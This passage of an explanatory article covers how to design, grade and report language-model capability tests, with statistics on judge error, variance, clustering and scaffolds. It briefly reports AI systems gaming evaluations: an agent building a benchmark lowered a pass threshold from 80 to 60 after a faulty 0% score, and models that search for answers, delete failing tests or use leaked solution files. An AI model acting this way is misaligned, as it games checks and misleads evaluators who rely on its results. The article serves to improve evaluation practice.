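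The limit can be much lower than 2 if the new model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. On questions with two possible answers, a judge that grades by its own answers will accept all of this model's mistakes, because it makes the same ones. It will also reject every correct answer the model gives where the judge is wrong. Each human label is then worth at most 1.125. Among several such models, the judge's raw scores rank the best one last.

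### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

Both the Rogan-Gladen correction and PPI rely entirely on the labelled sample for what they know about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* adds limits on how bad the judge can be. It starts from maximum likelihood, which looks for the values of $p$, TPR and FPR that make the observed results most probable. In the running example, this means maximising

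$$76\log(p\,\text{TPR}) + 4\log(p(1-\text{TPR})) + 36\log((1-p)\,\text{FPR}) + 84\log((1-p)(1-\text{FPR})) + 1120\log q + 880\log(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the judge's pass rate from the observed-score formula. The first four terms come from the 200 labelled responses and the last two from the 2,000 that only the judge graded. Without limits, this method is about as precise as PPI++.

The constrained version searches only within a range for each error rate. The evaluator can set the ranges from outside knowledge about the judge, but the paper uses 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled sample. For the judge in the example, that would keep the FPR between about 26% and 35%. The ranges narrow as the evaluator adds labels. The constraint has the most effect when the labelled sample is small and the unlabelled grades would otherwise pull the estimated rates to implausible values.

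In the extreme case where the evaluator knows both rates exactly, the margin in the example would fall from 5.4 points with PPI++ to 3.0, which would otherwise take about 1,000 human labels. But if the evaluator fixed the FPR at 25% when it was really 30%, the estimate would be almost 4 points too high. More data would shrink the margin without removing that bias, so a method that places no limits on the rates would eventually do better. When the model is usually right, a wrong TPR causes a larger error in the estimate than an equally wrong FPR.

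The gains are modest when the ranges are taken from the data. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the constrained method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. Gains were largest when labels were scarce. The paper's theory covers only fixed values of the rates, not ranges calculated from the same labels that the method reuses. It also covers only pass/fail grades.

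Using human labels from other models could save more labelling work. AICET's group used human labels for five models' feedback, which took about 200 hours to produce, to estimate each judge's error rates and then predict the quality of another model's feedback. The largest error was 1.2 points, compared with 14.8 for a majority vote of the 14 judges and 2.8 for a rule that rejected feedback if at least four judges did. But the group had human labels for only six models, so each time it could test the predictions on at most one. The method also assumes that judges catch a new model's mistakes as often as those of the first five. If the new model's mistakes are harder to spot, the method will overestimate its quality, and the evaluator will need human labels for that model to find out.

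## How should a capability test be designed and reported?

Human labels can correct a judge's scores after a test is over. An evaluator can prevent many other errors by making the main decisions before the test begins, in this order:

1. Write down the claim that the score should support.
2. Choose questions that bear on the claim.
3. Choose the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.
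4. Settle the prompt and the settings on separate development questions.
5. Fix the grader and check its verdicts against human ones.
6. Run the test and read some of the responses before trusting the score.
7. Report the score, its margin of error and all of these choices.

Suppose an accounting firm wants a model to answer its clients' tax questions. Clients will ask once and act on the answer, so the claim to test is that the model usually answers such questions correctly on the first attempt. The firm draws 260 questions at random from last year's emails, and two accountants agree on an answer key.

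If the firm made these choices after seeing some results, it could pick the ones that made the model look good. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments and even drafting the report before testing the model.

### Does the test fit the claim?

Many published benchmarks are weak on the first two steps. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

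These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the same mathematics with awkward numbers. An accountancy exam could similarly mislead the tax firm, because exam questions usually supply all the relevant facts, while clients' emails often leave some out.

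A question can also test more than one skill. A model may get a client's question wrong because it misread the email or because it didn't know the tax rule. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately. The firm could rewrite some of the emails as plain questions and see how much the score rises.

Scores on other tests provide further evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria from the social sciences. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the firm's test measures tax knowledge, its scores should track those on other tax tests more closely than those on a poetry test. The second criterion matters a lot for language models because a stronger model tends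 to do better at almost everything, so even scores on unrelated tests may correlate.

### Attempts, selection and grader

The claim also determines how many attempts to make, how to combine them and who should grade them.

| Claim | Attempts per question | Selection rule | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model usually answers correctly the first time | One or more | Average all the grades | Answer key, with a model judge to match wording |
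| A programmer who can test drafts will get working code within ten | At least ten | Any pass counts | Thorough hidden tests |
| A product that picks among its own drafts gives correct answers | One or more full runs of the product | The product's own choice | Answer key that the product can't see |
| An agent will complete the same task five times in a row | At least five | All must pass | Check of the final result, such as the database |
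| One model writes better summaries than another | One or more from each model | Average, compared question by question | Judge from a third family, corrected with human labels for each model |
| This proof is correct | Any number, with the total disclosed | The best attempt | Proof checker or expert |

The tax firm's claim is the first one in the table. It decides on four runs and will count all of them.

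### Choosing the prompt on other questions

The firm sets aside 60 of its 260 questions for trying out prompts and keeps the other 200 for the test. Suppose it tried ten equally good prompts on the 200 test questions instead, ran each once and kept the highest score. If scores vary by chance between runs on the same questions with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, the highest score would be nearly 4 points too high on average.

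Running the winning prompt again would expose that kind of luck. But a prompt can also happen to suit these particular questions, perhaps because it mentions a tax rule that comes up in many of them, and only testing it on new questions would reveal that.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It suggests splitting a benchmark into two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With the firm's 260 questions, the final test would have only 52 to 78, giving a margin of error of roughly 9 to 11 points either way. The network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so the firm's 60 development questions are reasonable.

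According to the network, when several models take a test, they should always be graded the same way, but their prompts can differ. Using one prompt for every model makes sense if the evaluator wants to know how they respond to that prompt. To find out what each model can do at its best, the evaluator may need a different prompt for each. In that case, every model should get about the same amount of tuning, or the test will favour the one that got the most.

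### Fixing and checking the grader

Because its answers are in ordinary language, the firm uses a model judge with the answer key. It should fix the judge's version, prompt and pass mark before the test.

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much changing the judge can matter. The team at Meta built programming benchmarks from changes the company's developers had already made. A coding agent attempts the same change, and a model judge compares the agent's patch with the developer's and scores it from 0 to 100. A patch passes if its score reaches a set threshold.

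One study tested stability by running every setting three times on two benchmarks, of 105 and 150 tasks. GPT-5.5 graded the results twice and Claude Opus 4.8 graded them once. Up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs, which would be 25 verdicts on 150 tasks. If each was equally likely to flip in either direction, the pass rate would typically move by about 3 points.

Even so, repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the task explained 65–73% and the grader 11–24%. Both findings can be true if many scores are close to the threshold, where a small change can flip a verdict.

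GPT-5.5 agreed fairly well with itself when it graded the same work again (Scott's π was 0.81). Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. If the tax firm had decided to buy any model that scored at least 65%, its choice of judge could easily determine whether a model qualified.

Changing the judge can change the ranking of the models. On Omni-MATH, for example, replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini put a different model first. Both judges in the Meta study were strong models with a reference patch to compare against, which probably helped them agree.

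An easy way to test a judge is to give it work whose correct grade is already known. Shahidi and colleagues' judge always passed the developers' patches and never passed a patch that only added a comment or was written for a different task. It passed 8–28% of patches that included only half of the changed files. When the researchers hid the developer's patch from the judge, it passed 90–100% of the patches from each of four models, which made the benchmark nearly useless for telling the models apart.

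These checks don't reveal whether the judge wrongly fails good work. Engineers reviewed 58 of the judge's verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge had failed a patch for lacking details that the task description never mentioned. The engineers could see the judge's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The tax firm's accountants should therefore grade a random sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and use the results to correct the judge's score.

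### Reading the responses first

A software fault can look like a lack of ability. In one of Meta's benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because the name used to request the model was invalid. The AI agent building the benchmark took the score as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60. The team later retracted its approval of that version and now checks that each model has run before looking at the scores.

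A high score can also overstate what a model can do, because the model may search for the answers online, delete a failing test or find a solution file left in the test environment. The network advises evaluators to start with small runs and read the transcripts, especially those of failures and odd results, and to use a model to scan the rest for signs of cheating.

Sometimes the responses come from a different model from the one being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety filters checked each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers found that the system refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers could miss it.

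Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) measures the effect for the next version. Vals AI, an independent testing company, let two older Claude models step in when Fable 5.1 refused. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score was 85.0% with this help and 79.0% if every task that needed it counted as a failure. On SRE Bench, where the older models helped with 74% of the tasks, the score fell from 22.9% to 10.7%. The higher scores describe what a customer with the same set-up would get. The lower scores are closer to what Fable 5.1 did alone, but they probably understate its ability, because a model may refuse a task it could have done.

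### Error bars for 200 questions and four runs

A score varies because the evaluator could have drawn different questions and because the model could have answered the same questions differently. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give a formula that separates the two. If a benchmark has $n$ questions and the model answers each one $k$ times, the variance of its average score is

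$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{nk}$$

where $\mu$ is the average success probability and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the success probabilities from question to question. The first term is the variation between questions, and the second is the variation between runs. More runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose the firm's model has an average success probability of 0.60 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.12, which means it answers many of the questions correctly either nearly every time or almost never. With 200 questions and four runs, the first term is 0.12/200, or 0.00060, and the second is 0.12/800, or 0.00015. They add up to 0.00075, and the square root of that gives a standard error of 2.7 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.4 points either way.

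The firm can find the standard error without knowing $\sigma^2$ by averaging the four grades for each question, taking the standard deviation of the 200 averages (about 0.387 here) and dividing it by the square root of 200. Miller recommends this method and warns against treating all 800 grades as independent, which would wrongly shrink the margin to 3.4 points.

Zhang, Cai and Chen instead suggest replacing $\sigma^2$ in their formula with the variance of the observed averages. With only a few runs, this counts some of the noise twice, because the observed averages already include variation between runs. In the example, this substitution gives a margin of 5.8 points.

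The next table compares ways of spending the firm's effort, with the same success probabilities throughout.

| Questions | Runs | Responses | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.8 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | ±5.4 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±4.8 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | ±4.2 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | ±3.4 |

For the same number of responses, asking more questions is always better than repeating the same ones. But the firm's accountants have to write and check an answer for every new question, while running the model again costs little. Repeated runs also show which questions the model gets right only some of the time.

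If the firm cared only about accuracy on these 200 questions, called benchmark accuracy, the variation between questions would not matter and the margin would be 2.4 points. The firm wants to know how accurate the model will be for next year's clients, which is a question of generalized accuracy, so it should use the wider margin. When NIST compared 22 models, it noted that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

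NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every language model together. They can give narrower margins for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions about the data. They also show where the variation in results comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. Their results on individual questions were more consistent in the table-reading task than in the logical-fallacy task, but varied more from one question to another.

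Knowing how much scores should vary by chance can help an evaluator spot faults. Zhang, Cai and Chen collected 50 responses to every question from four open models. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,187 questions, Qwen 2.5 7B's best and worst single runs were 1.3 points apart, but Llama 3.1 8B's were 10.0 points apart. Random sampling can't plausibly explain Llama's gap, because with that many questions the standard deviation of a single run's score would be less than half a point. Something else must have differed between Llama's runs, such as a software setting.

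Repeated runs can also help find errors in the answer key. One team selected 18 school mathematics questions that Llama 3.1 70B almost always got wrong while giving fairly consistent answers. They checked the questions by hand and found that 44% had a wrong reference answer or were ambiguous.

### Related questions

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the firm's 200 questions came from 50 clients, four from each. Questions from one client may all concern the same unusual business, so a model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right. Evaluators call a group of related questions like this a cluster.

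Miller gives a clustered standard error that adds up how far the scores within each cluster move together. When every cluster has $m$ questions and the average correlation between two questions in a cluster is $r$, the variance grows by a factor of about

$$1+(m-1)r$$

With $m=4$ and $r=0.4$, the factor is 2.2, and the firm's margin grows from 5.4 to 8.0 points. If the correlation were 1, three of each client's four questions would add no information, and the margin would be 10.7 points, the same as for 50 independent questions.

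The adjustment can be large on real benchmarks. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models. The clustered error was about three times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which repeats the same math questions in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

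### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model scores 66% on the firm's 200 questions, with the same standard error of 2.7 points. For simplicity, assume the questions are independent. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the difference between them has a margin of error of 7.6 points, so the 6-point lead could be due to chance.

But both models answered the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. This is equivalent to

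$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is now the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. If it is 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to 5.4 points, and the second model's lead becomes statistically significant. This improvement costs nothing, but it requires the score on every question, so a reader who has only two published averages can't make use of it.

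The firm was somewhat lucky to find a significant result. If the second model really is 6 points better, a test of this size would show a significant lead only about 59% of the time. Evaluators can work this out in advance with a power calculation. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ with 80% probability, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

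questions, where $v$ is the variance of the differences between the two models' average scores on each question. Here $v$ is 0.15, so 200 questions are enough to detect a difference of 7.7 points. Detecting 3 points would take about 1,300 questions. Miller reaches a similar figure with different assumptions and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

### More tasks or more scaffolds

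An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the ARC Prize as reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one harness and 99% with a new one on ARC-AGI-3, its test of unfamiliar interactive environments. Error bars from repeated runs with the first harness would not have revealed a gap that large.

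*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this problem affects rankings, using about 31,000 attempts from 22 benchmarks. Its reliability coefficient is near 1 when a ranking would hold up under new conditions and near 0 when the ranking depends mostly on the test conditions. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, regardless of scaffold.

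For a benchmark with $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. The other terms are noise for this purpose. $\sigma_{IM}^2$ arises because some models do particularly well or badly on certain tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ because some do particularly well or badly with certain scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ covers everything else.

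Suppose the first three variances are all 1 and the last is 3.29, the value that their statistical model fixes. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't shrink the scaffold term. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.78.

The benchmarks they studied behave in much the same way. With the existing scaffolds, adding any number of similar tasks would improve the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. For a claim about agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These projections assume that future tasks and scaffolds will resemble those in the data, and many of the benchmarks had data from only two or three scaffolds.

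A company that will use only one scaffold doesn't need to test others. The tax firm, for example, should test the model inside the software its clients will use, and make its claim about the model and software together.

### What to report

The firm could report that the model answered 60% of clients' tax questions correctly on the first attempt, with a 95% interval of 52% to 68%. It would add that the test used 200 questions from 50 clients and counted all four runs, and that the interval allows for related questions. It would also name the model version, effort setting, prompt, scaffold and judge, and give the judge's error rates. If the firm had corrected the score for those errors, it would need a wider interval to include the uncertainty in that correction.

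Official guidance recommends reporting much of this information, but following it is voluntary so far. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide covering how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

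The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want several runs to be a basic requirement, because one run can't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Their argument is strong when the agent will act without supervision. Someone who only needs to estimate pass@1 may do better to spend the money on running more questions once each.

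The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to keep full logs from the model and the judge, and to record which company served the model. Companies may run the same model at lower numerical precision or with a shorter input limit, which can change the results.

Developers already publish some of these details. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that examined the system card, Anthropic's scores for Fable 5 are averages over five trials at the highest effort setting unless it states otherwise, and its figures for competitors come from the competitors' own reports. The average of five trials is a fair estimate of pass@1. The comparison with competitors is less reliable because they may have used different prompts, scaffolds and numbers of attempts.

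The effort setting alone can more than double a score. On FrontierCode Diamond, a programming test, models in the Fable 5 family went from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at the highest. But more effort isn't always better. Two days after publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". A developer that tries every setting on the test questions and reports only the best score makes the same mistake as an evaluator who picks a prompt that way.

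Publishing the results for each setting avoids this problem and lets buyers weigh the cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 costs $3.76 per task on its main index at the highest setting and $2.72 at the next-highest.

Independent leaderboards can still disagree. Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5.1 at 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, over 6 points higher than Vals AI does. The two leaderboards may have used different scaffolds or handled refusals differently. A buyer who compared one model's score from the first with another model's score from the second could easily choose the wrong model.

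In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for the model, OpenAI discloses that it turned off Astra's production safeguards for ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to measure what the model is capable of, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get it to do. Because Astra might have seen the older flaws in training, OpenAI also built a new version of the test from flaws found in the previous three months.

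OpenAI added a similar qualification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after its release. The update identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training and says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Epoch AI has been just as open about its FrontierMath answer key, publishing how many problems it corrected and how many it removed.
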